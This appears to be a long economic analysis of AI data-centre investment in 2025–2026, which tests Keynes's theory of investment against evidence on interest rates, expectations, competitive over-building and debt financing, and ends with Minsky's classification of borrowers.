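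The best evidence comes from rate changes that had nothing to do with AI. The Fed started raising rates in 2022 because of inflation that predated the AI boom, whereas AI and energy prices both contributed to the 2026 increase. The 2022 episode is therefore easier to interpret, and it was also larger. Sharpe and Suarez's survey avoids the problem by asking firms about a change in borrowing costs with demand held constant, but it predates the AI boom by a decade.

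The Fed's policy rate also leaves out part of the hyperscalers' borrowing costs. In July the gap between yields on their bonds and yields on other highly rated companies' bonds widened further, according to the Fed's minutes for that month. The hyperscalers' heavy bond sales were at least part of the reason. A study that used only the policy rate would underestimate how much their borrowing costs had risen, and might wrongly conclude that their investment doesn't respond to interest rates.

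### Crowding out

Keynes's theory is about total investment, because employment depends on how much the whole economy spends. In the United States, the AI boom has so far changed what companies and households invest in more than how much they invest. *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (Horwich, 2026) reports that private investment has stayed roughly flat as a share of GDP since 2018, while the share of housing has fallen and the share of other construction has fallen a little. Alisdair McKay, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, told Horwich that one would expect a country with such a good opportunity to invest more, "but we have not done that in the aggregate".

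If 55% of the hyperscalers' spending takes place in the United States, their US spending rose from about 0.3% of GDP in 2022 to about 1.3% in 2026. Total investment was flat, so all other investment must have shrunk by about 1% of GDP.

Data centres may have caused only part of that decline. The Fed was keeping rates high to fight inflation, which would have depressed housing even without an AI boom. Data centres also make building materials more expensive and may attract money that would otherwise have financed homes. Horwich describes these effects but does not estimate how much of the fall in housing each caused.

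Interest rates did little to slow investment by AI companies, but they slowed house-building, and the sum of the two has been fairly steady. This counts against a strong version of Keynes's claim that interest rates cannot steady investment, because a central bank that cares only about the total does not need every industry to respond.

But the burden then falls on ordinary investment, which was Keynes's complaint about American interest rates in 1929. Paul Donovan, chief economist at UBS Global Wealth Management, makes a similar point about 2026 in remarks that Lichtenberg quotes. Donovan thinks that AI demand is "largely beyond the Fed's reach" and that offsetting it would require "near-recessionary conditions" in the parts of the economy that do respond. Those parts include households with mortgages and small firms that borrow to pay wages.

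The economy may still depend heavily on AI spending even if total investment is steady. Slok estimated in November that AI investment had provided about 65% of US economic growth over the previous three quarters, though that figure would be somewhat lower after subtracting imported chips and equipment. The investment share could have stayed flat over that period if other investment was weak.

If AI spending fell by a quarter from its 2026 level, the direct loss would be about 0.3% of American GDP, and part of that would fall on foreign chip-makers. Even if lower interest rates did nothing for data centres, they could then revive house-building, which they supported after the Fed's cuts of 2001. Total investment might then hold up reasonably well while the supply of new compute shrank.

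## Does AI investment follow changes in expectations?

Keynes's theory claims that firms invest more when they expect new capital to earn more, and that these expectations are unreliable and usually too high in a boom. Either claim could be true without the other. A company may build on forecasts that turn out to be right, or it may build too much because a rival is building, regardless of what it expects the data centres to earn.

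Economists have good evidence that American businesses' investment spending follows their forecasts. They also have evidence that these forecasts are biased, though they disagree about why. There is less evidence on AI because no hyperscaler publishes what it expects a server to earn in its fourth year.

### Analysts' forecasts and business investment

*Long-Term Expectations and Aggregate Fluctuations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2024) is the closest general test of Keynes's account. Since 1981, stock analysts have regularly forecast how fast each company's earnings will grow over the next three to five years, about the working life of an AI server. The paper combines these forecasts for S&P 500 companies into one measure of long-term optimism.

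They then measured how business investment, relative to the existing capital stock, changed in the ten quarters after optimism rose or fell. They controlled for the previous three years of investment growth, inflation, share returns and changes in the Federal Reserve's policy rate. This makes it less likely that they mistook the effect of a boom already under way, or of a rate cut, for the effect of optimism.

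When optimism rose by one standard deviation (a fairly large but not rare change), investment growth was about 3% higher than usual within a year. The effect had mostly gone after five quarters and then reversed. Two years after the rise in optimism, investment growth was about 2.6% lower than usual.

If 55% of the hyperscalers' spending takes place in the United States, their planned increase for 2026 would add roughly $200 billion there, or between 3% and 4% of all American private fixed investment. This increase from one industry would be about as large as the rise that an ordinary wave of optimism produces across the whole economy.

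The reversal fits Keynes's theory, but he expected a sudden collapse, whereas Bordalo and colleagues found a fall about as large and as gradual as the rise. Averaging over several cycles could hide sudden collapses, because the crashes came at different intervals after optimism rose.

Bordalo and colleagues found that changes in optimism helped to predict later investment, while investment rarely helped to predict optimism. However, they say they "cannot prove" that swings in belief cause investment cycles. Analysts may become optimistic because they notice good news, such as a rush of new orders, before it shows up in the investment figures. Optimism may raise investment through lenders, who charge risky companies less when the outlook seems good. Bordalo and colleagues think easier finance may explain most of the initial rise in investment.

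Four decades also contain only a few large booms, and the dot-com bubble could dominate the result. To check this, the researchers repeated the test on individual companies, using more than 129,000 observations and removing anything that affected all companies at the same time. Companies whose outlook had improved invested more at first. Those with very high forecasts later cut back, most sharply after three to four and a half years.

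### What finance chiefs expect and what they spend

Gennaioli, Ma and Shleifer (2016), in *Expectations and Investment*, used the forecasts of finance chiefs, who have more say than analysts over what their companies build. Their data come from the same Duke University survey that Sharpe and Suarez used to study interest rates. Each quarter, finance chiefs report how much they expect their company's earnings and capital spending to change over the next 12 months.

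Gennaioli and colleagues found that when finance chiefs as a group raised their forecast of earnings growth by one percentage point, they planned to raise investment growth by about 0.6 points. At individual companies the figure was 0.4 points. Actual investment followed the plans fairly closely, with a correlation of 0.78. The link between earnings forecasts and investment held after the researchers allowed for share prices, credit spreads, cash flow and economic uncertainty. Tobin's q added very little predictive power. Share returns over the previous year helped predict investment plans, but finance chiefs' own forecasts remained important.

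The survey allows a rough comparison with interest rates. The middle half of the finance chiefs' forecasts ran from 2% to 15%, and a forecast at the top of that range would go with about five points more planned investment growth than one at the bottom. Sharpe and Suarez's results would imply that investment falls about 4% after a one-point rise in borrowing costs, if each firm that reacted cut its investment by a quarter. If that guess is right, an ordinary difference in forecasts goes with about as large a change in investment as a one-point change in rates. Keynes's view still holds up if forecasts often change by that much, but the gap between the effects of expectations and interest rates is smaller than the single-server examples suggested.

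Companies that plan to expand may also expect the expansion to raise their earnings. Gennaioli and colleagues think this effect is too small to explain their results, because one year's investment adds little to a company's capital and takes time to produce any sales. Companies whose finance chiefs were more optimistic about the American economy also invested more, and a company's own expansion plans are unlikely to change its finance chief's view of the whole economy much.

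The forecasts' one-year horizon is a bigger limitation, because Keynes was writing about the whole life of an asset. Gennaioli and colleagues argue that forecasts for the next year carry information about later years. When analysts expect unusually high profits relative to a company's assets next year, they expect about 83% of the excess to remain a year later and 73% the year after that. This is close to the convention Keynes described, in which people assume that the present will continue.

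The accelerator theory could explain some of the same results. A company with a full order book has good reason to forecast higher earnings and to build, even if it has no view about the distant future.

### The DeepSeek shock of January 2025

Investors' view of AI spending has changed suddenly several times since 2023. The first large test came from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released R1 on 20 January 2025. The model came close to the best American ones on reasoning problems, and DeepSeek had said that the final training run for its underlying model cost less than $6 million.

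A week later, Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day and the company lost nearly $600 billion of market value. Investors feared that AI would need far fewer chips than the hyperscalers were planning to buy. Meta's shares rose slightly that day, which suggests that investors expected cheaper AI to hurt the seller of chips more than the buyers.

The buyers did not cut their plans. Meta announced its 2025 budget three days before the crash and repeated it two days after, and Microsoft kept to its plan to spend about $80 billion in the year to June. Alphabet and Amazon announced large increases the following week. The table compares the plans with Wachter and Wachter's figures for actual spending, in billions of dollars.

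| Company | Spent in 2024 | Planned for 2025 after the shock | Spent in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 83 | about 100 | 132 |
| Alphabet | 53 | 75 | 91 |
| Meta | 39 | 60–65 | 72 |

Together the three companies spent about a quarter more than they had planned in the weeks around the crash. If we measure expectations by share prices, this counts against Keynes's theory, because expectations fell and spending rose.

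But managers read the news differently from shareholders. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, cited the Victorian economist William Stanley Jevons, who had observed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. If cheaper AI attracts enough new users, a data centre may earn more even though each answer sells for less. Nobody could calculate in January 2025 whether the growth in use would outweigh the fall in price, so the same facts could support opposite forecasts. Spending did not follow the stock market over a few weeks, but we can't tell from this episode whether it followed managers' own expectations, which may have risen.

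### Spending forecasts in 2026

The hyperscalers revised their spending forecasts several times in 2026. The midpoints for Amazon, Alphabet and Meta in Fitzgerald's table add up to $505 billion in January, $557.5 billion in July and $560 billion in October. This total excludes Microsoft, which gave no annual figure in January. Nearly all of the increase came between January and July.

Higher expected returns could explain the increase, but so could two other changes. Sales were growing fast, with Anthropic's revenue more than doubling in the second quarter, so the companies may have been building for customers they already had. Components also cost more, as Meta said when it raised its forecast in April. A company can spend more on the same number of servers without becoming more optimistic. It still has to expect enough income to cover the higher price, so the increase is some evidence of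 confidence, though weak.

The October forecasts are weaker evidence of a change of mood, because by the end of September the four largest companies had already spent over $515 billion of the $720–740 billion they planned for the year. Amazon's results in October disappointed Wall Street, according to Fitzgerald, but Amazon did not cut its plans. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts, "We can fund this plan."

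Managers also commented on the distant earnings that Keynes had in mind. Amazon said AWS could reach a trillion dollars of revenue within five to ten years. Meta said its AI model Muse would be "highly profitable over multiple years" if computing efficiency kept improving quickly. Both companies had high expectations and were spending heavily, as Keynes would predict. But executives defending a large budget will probably say such things whatever their reason for building, so these statements are poor evidence of what caused the spending.

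### Anthropic's shares after the listing

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each in its initial public offering. They opened on 19 November 2026 at $111.50 (CNA, *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*, 2026). Five days later they fell as low as $75.61 and closed at $81.91 (Faridi, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*, 2026). On 3 December they reached $123.18 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise*, 2026), about 50% above the 24 November close.

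*Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) linked the weak start to worries about the debt behind data centres, the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive and the election of lawmakers opposed to data centres. Some of this could affect AI's earnings over the next five years, but it is hard to believe that the outlook worsened by a quarter in five days and then improved by half in nine days.

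The swings could have happened even if investors were rational, because the price of a fast-growing company is very sensitive to its expected long-run growth rate. If investors require a return of 10% a year and expect payouts to grow at 7% a year forever, a share is worth about 33 times next year's payout. If they expect 8% growth, it is worth 50 times. An extra percentage point of expected growth therefore raises the price by half, and nobody can forecast long-run growth that precisely.

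The same change hardly affects the value of a server. At a required return of 10%, a server that earns 30 in its first year is worth 129 if its income grows 7% a year for five years, and 131 if it grows 8%. The effects differ because shareholders own a claim on profits forever, while most data-centre spending goes on equipment that lasts a few years. Managers can therefore sensibly ignore much of what moves AI share prices, and a large fall in those prices doesn't necessarily mean that a bust in spending will follow.

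Share prices do affect companies that need to sell shares. To raise $10 billion, Anthropic would have had to issue about 90 million shares at the opening price, but 132 million at the 24 November low. A price that stayed low for a year or two could limit how much computing Anthropic rents, and therefore how much Amazon and Google build for it. Anthropic had ample cash in November, so two weeks of volatility made little difference.

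The hyperscalers normally revise their spending forecasts only when they publish quarterly results, so any reaction to November's fall in technology shares should appear in late January and early February 2027. If they make large cuts to their forecasts then, while customer orders are still rising, that would be better evidence for Keynes's theory than anything in 2025 or 2026.

### Working out beliefs from the spending itself

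Since managers do not publish their forecasts, Wachter and Wachter work backwards from what they spend. They divide the economy into an AI sector and everything else, and assume that each sector's output, Y, depends on its productivity, z, and its capital, K:

Y = z^(1−α) × K^α

The model sets α at one third. Companies add capital until the extra output from one more unit just covers its user cost. The amount of capital they want in this model rises in proportion to productivity, so it doubles if productivity doubles.

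The five hyperscalers spent $155 billion in 2022. Wachter and Wachter assume this was just enough to replace the quarter of AI capital that wears out each year, which implies a stock of $620 billion. They then ask how large a jump in productivity would justify the $2,452 billion that the companies have spent or are likely to spend from 2024 to 2027.

Managers who spend $2,452 billion must believe that AI has become about 2.7 times as productive, if they are investing sensibly and expect no further jump. With that increase, companies would spend $155 billion on replacing old equipment in the first year, $1,047 billion on enlarging the stock to $1,667 billion, and $1,250 billion on maintaining it for three more years.

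On its own, a jump of that size would raise American GDP by about 5% by 2030. Wachter and Wachter get much larger figures by adding a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in both 2029 and 2030.

| Further jumps by 2030 | Probability | Increase in GDP from AI | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% |

The researchers chose a probability of 50% because it is the most uncertain anyone can be about a yes-or-no event, and because the resulting range covers most of the industry's own forecasts. The 5% comes from the investment data and the model, but the rest of the range depends on the 50%, which the spending figures don't imply.

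The calculation also assumes that expectations drive investment, so it cannot test whether they do. Wachter and Wachter say that their inference fails if companies are investing too much. One way this could happen is a bubble, in which managers believe in the 2.7-fold jump but are wrong. The calculation would then measure their beliefs correctly but give a bad forecast of GDP.

When companies are racing for market share, their spending may not reflect their beliefs about AI. If five companies each build enough capacity to serve 40% of the market, they build twice what the market needs, even if each has modest expectations for the technology. Their combined spending then implies more demand than any of them expects.

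The results for individual companies suggest that this is a real problem. The same method gives a jump of 2.0 for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle. Oracle's jump is probably the largest because it started from a small base and expects to win customers from its rivals, which the formula counts as higher productivity. A less likely explanation is that its managers are far more optimistic about AI than Amazon's.

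If a fifth of the spending from 2024 to 2027 is excess, the implied jump falls from 2.7 to about 2.2. The estimate could also be too low, because cautious managers, or companies that hold back supply to keep prices high, would spend less than their beliefs justify.

### Are the expectations too high?

Expectations can drive spending whether or not they are accurate. Bordalo and colleagues found that analysts' long-term forecasts of earnings growth were inaccurate. When optimism was one standard deviation higher, the forecasts exceeded actual earnings growth by an extra 3.7 percentage points a year over the next five years. Among individual companies, each extra percentage point of forecast growth went with only about 0.2 points of extra actual growth.

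Forecasts of short-term growth did not have this problem, as Keynes would have expected. Gennaioli and colleagues could also predict finance chiefs' forecasting errors from past profits, and some of their evidence suggests that finance chiefs extrapolate too much from recent results.

Bordalo and colleagues conclude that disappointment explains all of the later fall in investment, but they tested this using the errors they would predict from the level of optimism, not the actual disappointments. In effect, they showed that investment falls after forecasts have been very high. Disappointment is a natural explanation for that fall, but they did not measure it directly in this test.

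Shipping is a clearer case because researchers can see what ships cost and what they later earned. In *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment*, Greenwood and Hanson (2015) studied dry bulk ships, which carry cargo such as grain and coal. When ships were earning a lot, owners paid high prices for used ships and ordered many new ones, and then earned poor returns. Greenwood and Hanson argue that this happened because owners expected strong demand to last longer than it did and paid too little attention to the ships their competitors were ordering.

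In late 2026, four-year-old H100s were renting at high prices while the hyperscalers ordered record amounts of new equipment. In shipping, high rental prices and heavy ordering usually came before low returns. The comparison is imperfect. Ships last for decades, so a surplus takes years to clear, and demand for AI computing has been growing much faster than trade in grain or coal. Early buyers of H100s have also done well so far.

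### Being wrong without being irrational

Jeon (2017) argues in *Learning and Investment under Demand Uncertainty in Container Shipping* that a forecast can be wrong, and even look foolish later, although the forecaster made good use of the available information. Container lines ordered heavily before the 2008 financial crisis, when new ships were expensive, and many of the ships arrived two to four years later, when demand was weak. Most observers blame poor forecasting for these orders.

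In Jeon's model, companies don't know the pattern of demand, so they keep re-estimating it as new figures come in. They give recent years more weight, which is reasonable if the market may be changing. The model matched actual orders best when companies gave a ten-year-old observation 45% of the weight of the latest one. If they had known the true pattern of demand, though not its future course, they would have invested 17% less in total, and their investment would have been 22% less volatile. Unlike Greenwood and Hanson's shipowners, Jeon's companies correctly anticipate what their rivals will do.

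In the data, a company that gives recent years extra weight because the market may have changed can look almost identical to one that naively expects good times to last. The two explanations differ in whether someone at the time could have known better. Bordalo and colleagues used four decades of data to estimate how far optimism overshoots. An analyst in 1990 did not have those figures, so some errors that look predictable today may not have been predictable then.

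Learning is a particularly plausible explanation for AI investment. The hyperscalers are few and large, so they resemble container lines more than the many small owners of bulk ships. They also have only about four years of evidence on demand for AI models, nearly all of it from a period of growth. Even a sensible company may become very optimistic from that evidence and build too much.

Companies also learn by watching each other. *Herding Through Booms and Busts* (Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel, 2023) models a new technology whose value nobody knows. Investors have some private information, but much of it comes from the same news reports and early tests, so they can all be misled at once. When many of them invest, others reasonably take this as a good sign and invest too.

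In a hypothetical group of 100 new technologies, 45 are good and attract heavy early investment, 45 are poor and attract little, and 10 are poor but attract heavy investment because early tests were misleading. An investor who sees heavy investment should be 82% sure that the technology is good, because 45 of the 55 technologies that attract it are good. If good technologies meet ambitious sales targets in 60% of years and poor ones in 20%, the investor should be 69% sure after one missed target, 53% after two and 36% after three. If investors stop investing when they are less than half sure, they all stop after the third miss, even without dramatic news or errors of reasoning.

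In the full model, the crash is faster still. While nearly every company is investing, each learns little from the others' decisions, because even the doubters are investing. When the most doubtful companies stop, they reveal what they privately thought, and the rest revise their views sharply. Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel adjusted the model to fit data from the dot-com years, and it produced a boom and recession broadly like the real one.

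If the hyperscalers behave like this, another increase from Amazon would change Microsoft's expectations very little, but a cut that Amazon blamed on weak demand would change them a lot. Microsoft's own cut in October had no such effect on the others, presumably because Microsoft blamed late deliveries.

So far, forecasters have more often expected too little from AI than too much. Wachter and Wachter note that in early 2026 the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus for the arrival of artificial general intelligence was about 2028, compared with about 2060 four years earlier. The hyperscalers also underestimated their own spending in 2025. This record does not directly support the claim that AI expectations are too high, but it does not refute it either, because in Keynes's account a boom looks successful until near its end, and the equipment ordered in 2026 has barely begun to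 earn anything.

Herding also makes a future bust harder to interpret. A collapse in spending after minor news would not prove that investors had overreacted, because one company's small cut can justify a large change of mind if it reveals doubts that others had kept to themselves. The forecasts that managers wrote for their own boards during the boom would be better evidence, since they would show whether managers already had doubts.

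## Competition and borrowing as causes of over-investment

A company can build too much even when its forecasts are right. If several firms want the same customers, each can gain by building more than its rivals, and together they may build far more than the customers need. *The AI investment race*, a July 2026 working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, models the AI boom this way. The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* uses the same kind of model, which it credits to Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul.

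### A contest for a few dominant positions

In the BIS model, firms compete for a few dominant positions in a market where the winners take most of the revenue. A simpler contest from economics textbooks has the same basic logic. Each firm's share of the market equals its share of total spending, so the profit of firm i is

profit = V × xi / (x1 + x2 + ... + xn) − xi

V is the total customers will pay, minus running costs. If V is fixed, a firm that spends more gains customers only by taking them from rivals. It counts its own gain but ignores their loss, which economists call an externality. If each firm chooses its most profitable level of spending given what the others spend, the n firms together spend V × (n − 1)/n. That is half of V with two firms and 80% of it with five, regardless of how little capacity customers need.

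Suppose two firms both know that customers will pay $400 billion and that $100 billion of data centres would be enough to serve them. The table shows each firm's profits in billions of dollars.

| A spends | B spends | A's profit | B's profit | Joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| 100 | 50 | 167 | 83 | 250 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 |

If both firms spend 50, A can earn 17 more by doubling its spending, which leaves B earning 67 less. B can then earn more by doubling its own spending. They stop at 100 each, because either firm would earn less by changing its spending alone: 83 if it cut back to 50, or 90 if it went up to 150. Together they have spent twice what the market needs, although both correctly forecast the market and each other's plans. They could avoid this by agreeing to build less, but competition law generally forbids such agreements.

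Both firms still make money, so a race alone does not produce a bust, but it leaves less room for bad luck. Suppose five firms know that the market is equally likely to be worth $600 billion or $200 billion. The average is $400 billion, so each firm spends $64 billion. If the market turns out to be worth $200 billion, each receives $40 billion and loses $24 billion. If they had split the necessary $100 billion equally, each would have spent $20 billion and made a profit even in the bad case.

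If the firms then expect the market to stay at $200 billion, the formula gives total spending of $160 billion in the next round, half of the previous $320 billion. This bust occurs even though no firm misjudged the odds.

### What early commitment and debt add

Firms in the BIS model also commit money before they know how productive AI will be, because an early start helps them win. In the five-firm example, a firm that waited until it knew the market was worth $200 billion would spend $32 billion instead of $64 billion. Committing early therefore makes a bust more likely as well as larger.

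Debt makes the losses worse by forcing companies to sell assets. AI hardware is specialised, so the natural buyers of one company's unwanted chips are other AI companies, which are probably in trouble at the same time. *The AI investment race* cites a 1992 paper in which Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny made this argument about specialised assets in general.

Suppose a company owns chips worth 100, owes 60, and has promised its lenders to keep its debt at or below 60% of the chips' value. If chip prices fall by 30%, its chips are worth 70 and it may owe only 42. To meet the limit, it has to sell chips worth 45 and use the money to repay debt, which leaves it with 25 of chips and 15 of debt. A company with the same chips that owed 30 would not have to sell anything. The first company's sales lower the price again, which may push other borrowers over their limits.

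Finally, the paper examines the network of stakes and debts that connects AI companies. When one firm fails, its investors and suppliers lose money and may fail too. The paper finds that these losses and failures spread more easily when the network is concentrated on a few firms.

### How much over-investment

The BIS paper fits its model to company accounts and disclosed deals. It estimates that firms invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount on what it calls a conservative baseline, and around three times the efficient amount where demand is less elastic (customers buy little more when the price falls).

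Demand matters because new capacity can attract new use as well as take customers from rivals. If owners can sell twice as much computing by cutting the price 30%, their total revenue rises by 40%, which helps pay for the extra capacity. If they have to halve the price to sell that much, total revenue stays the same, and a firm can increase its revenue only by taking it from rivals.

Token use rose sharply in November as prices fell. This is weak evidence that demand is elastic, and so for the lower estimate, because use was already growing quickly and it is hard to separate the effect of price cuts from that growth with one month of data.

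The five hyperscalers planned to spend $755 billion in 2026. On the lower estimate of over-investment, about $500 billion would have been efficient, and on the higher one, about $250 billion. Cutting spending to those levels would mean a fall of a third or two thirds, and either would be a bust. Spending could fall further for a while as companies used up their surplus equipment.

The BIS annual report uses the model to compare two outcomes if AI capital spending totals between $2 trillion and $4.5 trillion from 2025 to 2030. In the first, AI earns the revenue firms hoped for, while in the second its productivity is half as high and some of the financing unwinds. The report measures the sector's surplus as revenue minus capital spending and debt payments. This surplus shrinks as competition pushes spending up and could turn negative in the second outcome.

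The BIS also used evidence from past technology booms to set the numbers in this exercise, so the results aren't independent evidence that the AI boom resembles those booms.

### Do the assumptions fit AI?

Companies race hardest when few can win and the winners keep their position. Funcas' *The AI Gold Rush* (2026) argues that AI increasingly resembles cloud computing, where several companies may succeed, but only if they can keep investing on a huge scale. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all built large cloud businesses, so a company that comes third in AI may still do quite well. That prospect weakens the motive to race, but it also gives companies a reason to stay among the biggest spenders.

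A lead in AI models does not last long. oiip's *The Great AI Game* reports that open models, which anyone can download, consistently catch up with the best models within months. At the rate estimated in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), a frontier model that stays the same while its rivals improve would lose about 94% of its market share in a year. A short lead is worth less, so companies should spend less to win it. But they may also have to win it again every year, which would keep the race going.

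A company that falls behind may find it harder to win back customers than to regain a technical lead. According to Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips*, businesses are now signing multi-year contracts and building AI into their systems, which makes it costly to switch supplier later. This supports the BIS's assumption that companies gain from committing early. Andy Jassy of Amazon told analysts in October that it might be "more convenient" to spread the spending over 25 years, but that the opportunity was not arriving that slowly, Fitzgerald reports. His remark could reflect either a race with competitors or simply a large number of waiting customers.

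The most important objection is that AI companies may be investing less than would be best for society as a whole. Caixin Global's *America Risks an AI Bubble While China Risks Falling Behind* (2026) argues that large models lack the network effects that made older internet platforms near-monopolies, so other businesses get most of the benefits and private investors undervalue the models. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* estimates a similar gap. If rivals' strategies stay fixed, a planner who counted everyone's gains would value a small improvement in a model 17% more than its developer does.

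That estimate concerns better models rather than more data centres, and it leaves out how rivals react, which is central to the BIS argument. But it does point to an omission in the two-firm example, which counts only the firms' profits. If extra data centres make computing cheaper, users gain much of what the owners lose. The build-out could then benefit the world overall even if its investors lose money, but lenders and shareholders decide whether to keep funding it based on their own returns.

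### From cash to borrowing

Until recently, the large technology companies paid for their data centres out of their own income, so losing to a competitor would not have endangered their lenders. They now have little income to spare. By Fitzgerald's count, the four largest companies' free cash flow fell 70%, from $209.1 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62.4 billion in the year to September 2026. Most of that fall was recent, as the figure was still $150.6 billion in the year to June 2026.

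Some of that drop may be temporary. Alphabet's free cash flow in the third quarter was minus $9.1 billion, partly because it paid a European fine and bought inventory for chip systems that it plans to sell. But free cash flow will keep falling as long as capital spending grows so much faster than cash from operations. For example, a company with $100 of operating cash and $90 of capital spending has $10 left over. After a year at the recent growth rates, it has $123 of operating cash and $153 of capital spending, so it has to find $30 elsewhere.

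The companies have turned first to bonds. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and other large technology firms issued more than $100 billion of them in 2025, according to the BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026). Most of these bonds run for over five years, so short-term changes in interest rates matter little to a hyperscaler that has already borrowed. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report* that AI accounts for nearly half of all new investment-grade bonds, which are issued by fairly safe borrowers.

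Smaller companies and individual projects rely more on private credit, which means loans from investment funds rather than banks. Aldasoro and colleagues reported in January 2026 that these funds had lent over $200 billion to AI-related companies, up from almost nothing a decade earlier. They expected the total to reach $300–600 billion by 2030. Their definition of AI companies includes big data and cloud firms, so not all of the money is for AI data centres.

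The official and company figures measure different things and cannot be added together.

| Measure | Amount | Who and when |
|---|---|---|
| Free cash flow | $62 billion | Four hyperscalers, year to September 2026 |
| New bonds | Over $100 billion | Large US technology firms, 2025 |
| Private credit outstanding | Over $200 billion | AI-related companies, January 2026 |
| Future purchase commitments | $924 billion | Alphabet, end of September 2026 |
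| Leases not yet begun and other obligations | $152 billion | Alphabet, end of September 2026 |

Borrowing is set to increase. *The Fed doesn't know who's financing the $3 trillion AI boom* (Gomes, 2026) cites a Morgan Stanley projection of nearly $3 trillion of AI infrastructure spending worldwide through 2028, half of which would need outside finance. That projection may be too low, because the five American hyperscalers alone are on course to spend about $1.85 trillion in 2026 and 2027. Gomes, a finance professor at the Wharton School, thinks the Federal Reserve knows too little about who would bear the losses if revenues fell short.

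### Data centres that someone else owns

*Building AI on credit* (Eren 2026), a BIS article from March, notes that a growing share of the debt does not appear on the hyperscalers' balance sheets, and describes the usual arrangement. Investors set up a separate company to build and own a data centre, and the hyperscaler takes a minority stake. The new company borrows most of the cost from private credit funds, insurers and other institutions. It uses the rent from the hyperscaler's long lease to pay the interest. The hyperscaler may also guarantee some of the debt.

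New Left Review's *After AI* reports that a joint venture between Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl will own Meta's $30 billion Louisiana campus, while bondholders supply most of the money. Meta is due to start paying rent in 2029. *After AI* argues that Meta wants protection in case AI disappoints, which contradicts the optimistic story Meta tells investors.

The contract determines whether Meta has that protection. If Meta must pay rent for the whole life of the debt, or has guaranteed the debt, it has in effect borrowed the money. If it can leave early, the lenders may end up with a half-empty building. According to the BIS annual report, many such leases contain exit clauses, companies disclose the terms poorly, and some borrowers may have pledged the same asset to several lenders.

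A hyperscaler that used these clauses could shrink the build-out without cutting its reported capital spending. Detecting a bust therefore requires tracking leases as well as capital spending.

### When suppliers invest in their customers

Chip-makers and hyperscalers also buy shares in AI developers and neoclouds, which promise to buy chips or computing time from them, an arrangement called circular financing. Suppose a chip-maker invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends it all on chips that cost $4 billion to make. The chip-maker reports $10 billion of sales and owns a $10 billion stake, although no outside customer has paid for anything. In effect, it has exchanged chips that cost it $4 billion for a share in the developer.

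When a chip-maker invests in an AI developer that buys its chips, the investment is profitable if AI does well, but if the developer fails, the chip-maker loses both its investment and a customer. In the BIS model, failures spread through links of this kind.

In *Circular relationships among AI firms*, Frost, Kansal and colleagues (2026) found that AI firms supplied 55.2% of the money invested in other AI firms between 2021 and 2025. In 16.1% of the deals between AI firms, the investor and the recipient also had a supply relationship. These circular deals were larger on average and made up 46.4% of the value.

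Companies have ordinary reasons for such deals. Frost and colleagues point out that a developer needs secure access to chips, and that a supplier may know more about its customer's prospects than an outside investor does. Press totals for these deals are also unreliable. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) shows that figures of more than $800 billion and $1.15 trillion combine signed contracts with announcements and letters of intent, which a company can drop much more easily.

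### Why borrowers may care more about interest rates

In Econbrowser's *The Sustainability of AI Investment amidst High Interest Rates*, Menzie Chinn predicts that borrowing will make AI spending more sensitive to interest rates. His prediction rests on the well-known idea in corporate finance that companies use their own cash first because it is cheaper than outside money and depends less on market rates. Once they have spent that cash, the next data centre has to earn enough to pay bondholders.

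Suppose a company has 100 in cash and will fund any project that returns at least 5%. If those projects cost only 80 in total, it doesn't borrow, and a rise in bond yields from 6% to 7% makes no difference. If AI gives it projects that cost 150 in total and return more than 6%, it borrows 50. When yields rise to 7%, it drops the debt-funded projects that return between 6% and 7%.

Using cash has a cost too, because the company could have lent it at the market rate. Chinn's argument therefore works only if companies treat their own money as cheaper than borrowed money. Evidence that hurdle rates stay fixed for years suggests that many do something like this, but the 2012 survey of finance chiefs suggests that the effect on the hyperscalers would be modest.

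The Fed's policy rate is also only part of what a company pays to raise money. Chinn notes that some AI companies must pay a noticeable premium over Microsoft's borrowing rate, and that falling technology share prices raise the cost of selling equity. A smaller company could become unable to raise money even if the policy rate stayed the same. By December 2026, the Fed had raised its rate only once since the hyperscalers began to borrow heavily, so the evidence to test Chinn's prediction does not yet exist.

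### Minsky on borrowing during good times

Keynes thought that borrowers and lenders underestimate risk during a boom. The American economist Hyman Minsky made this the centre of his theory in *John Maynard Keynes* (1975) and later work. He thought a long run of good years is itself dangerous because, as loans get repaid, lenders ask for less security and borrowers leave themselves a smaller margin of safety, until an ordinary disappointment can ruin them.

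Minsky sorted borrowers by how much of their debt payments their income covers. In hedge finance, income covers both the interest and the repayment of the loan. In speculative finance, it covers only the interest, so the borrower needs a new loan to repay the old one when it falls due. In Ponzi finance, it does not cover even the interest, so the debt grows unless the borrower can sell assets at a higher price.

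Suppose a data centre costs 100 and its owner borrows 80 at 7% for five years. Repaying the loan in equal instalments takes 19.5 a year, while interest on the full 80 is 5.6 a year. An owner who earns 20 a year can just cover the instalments, which is hedge finance. A fall in rents alone can change this. If income drops to 12, the owner can pay the interest but not the full instalments, which is speculative finance. If income drops below 5.6, it doesn't cover even the interest, which is Ponzi finance.

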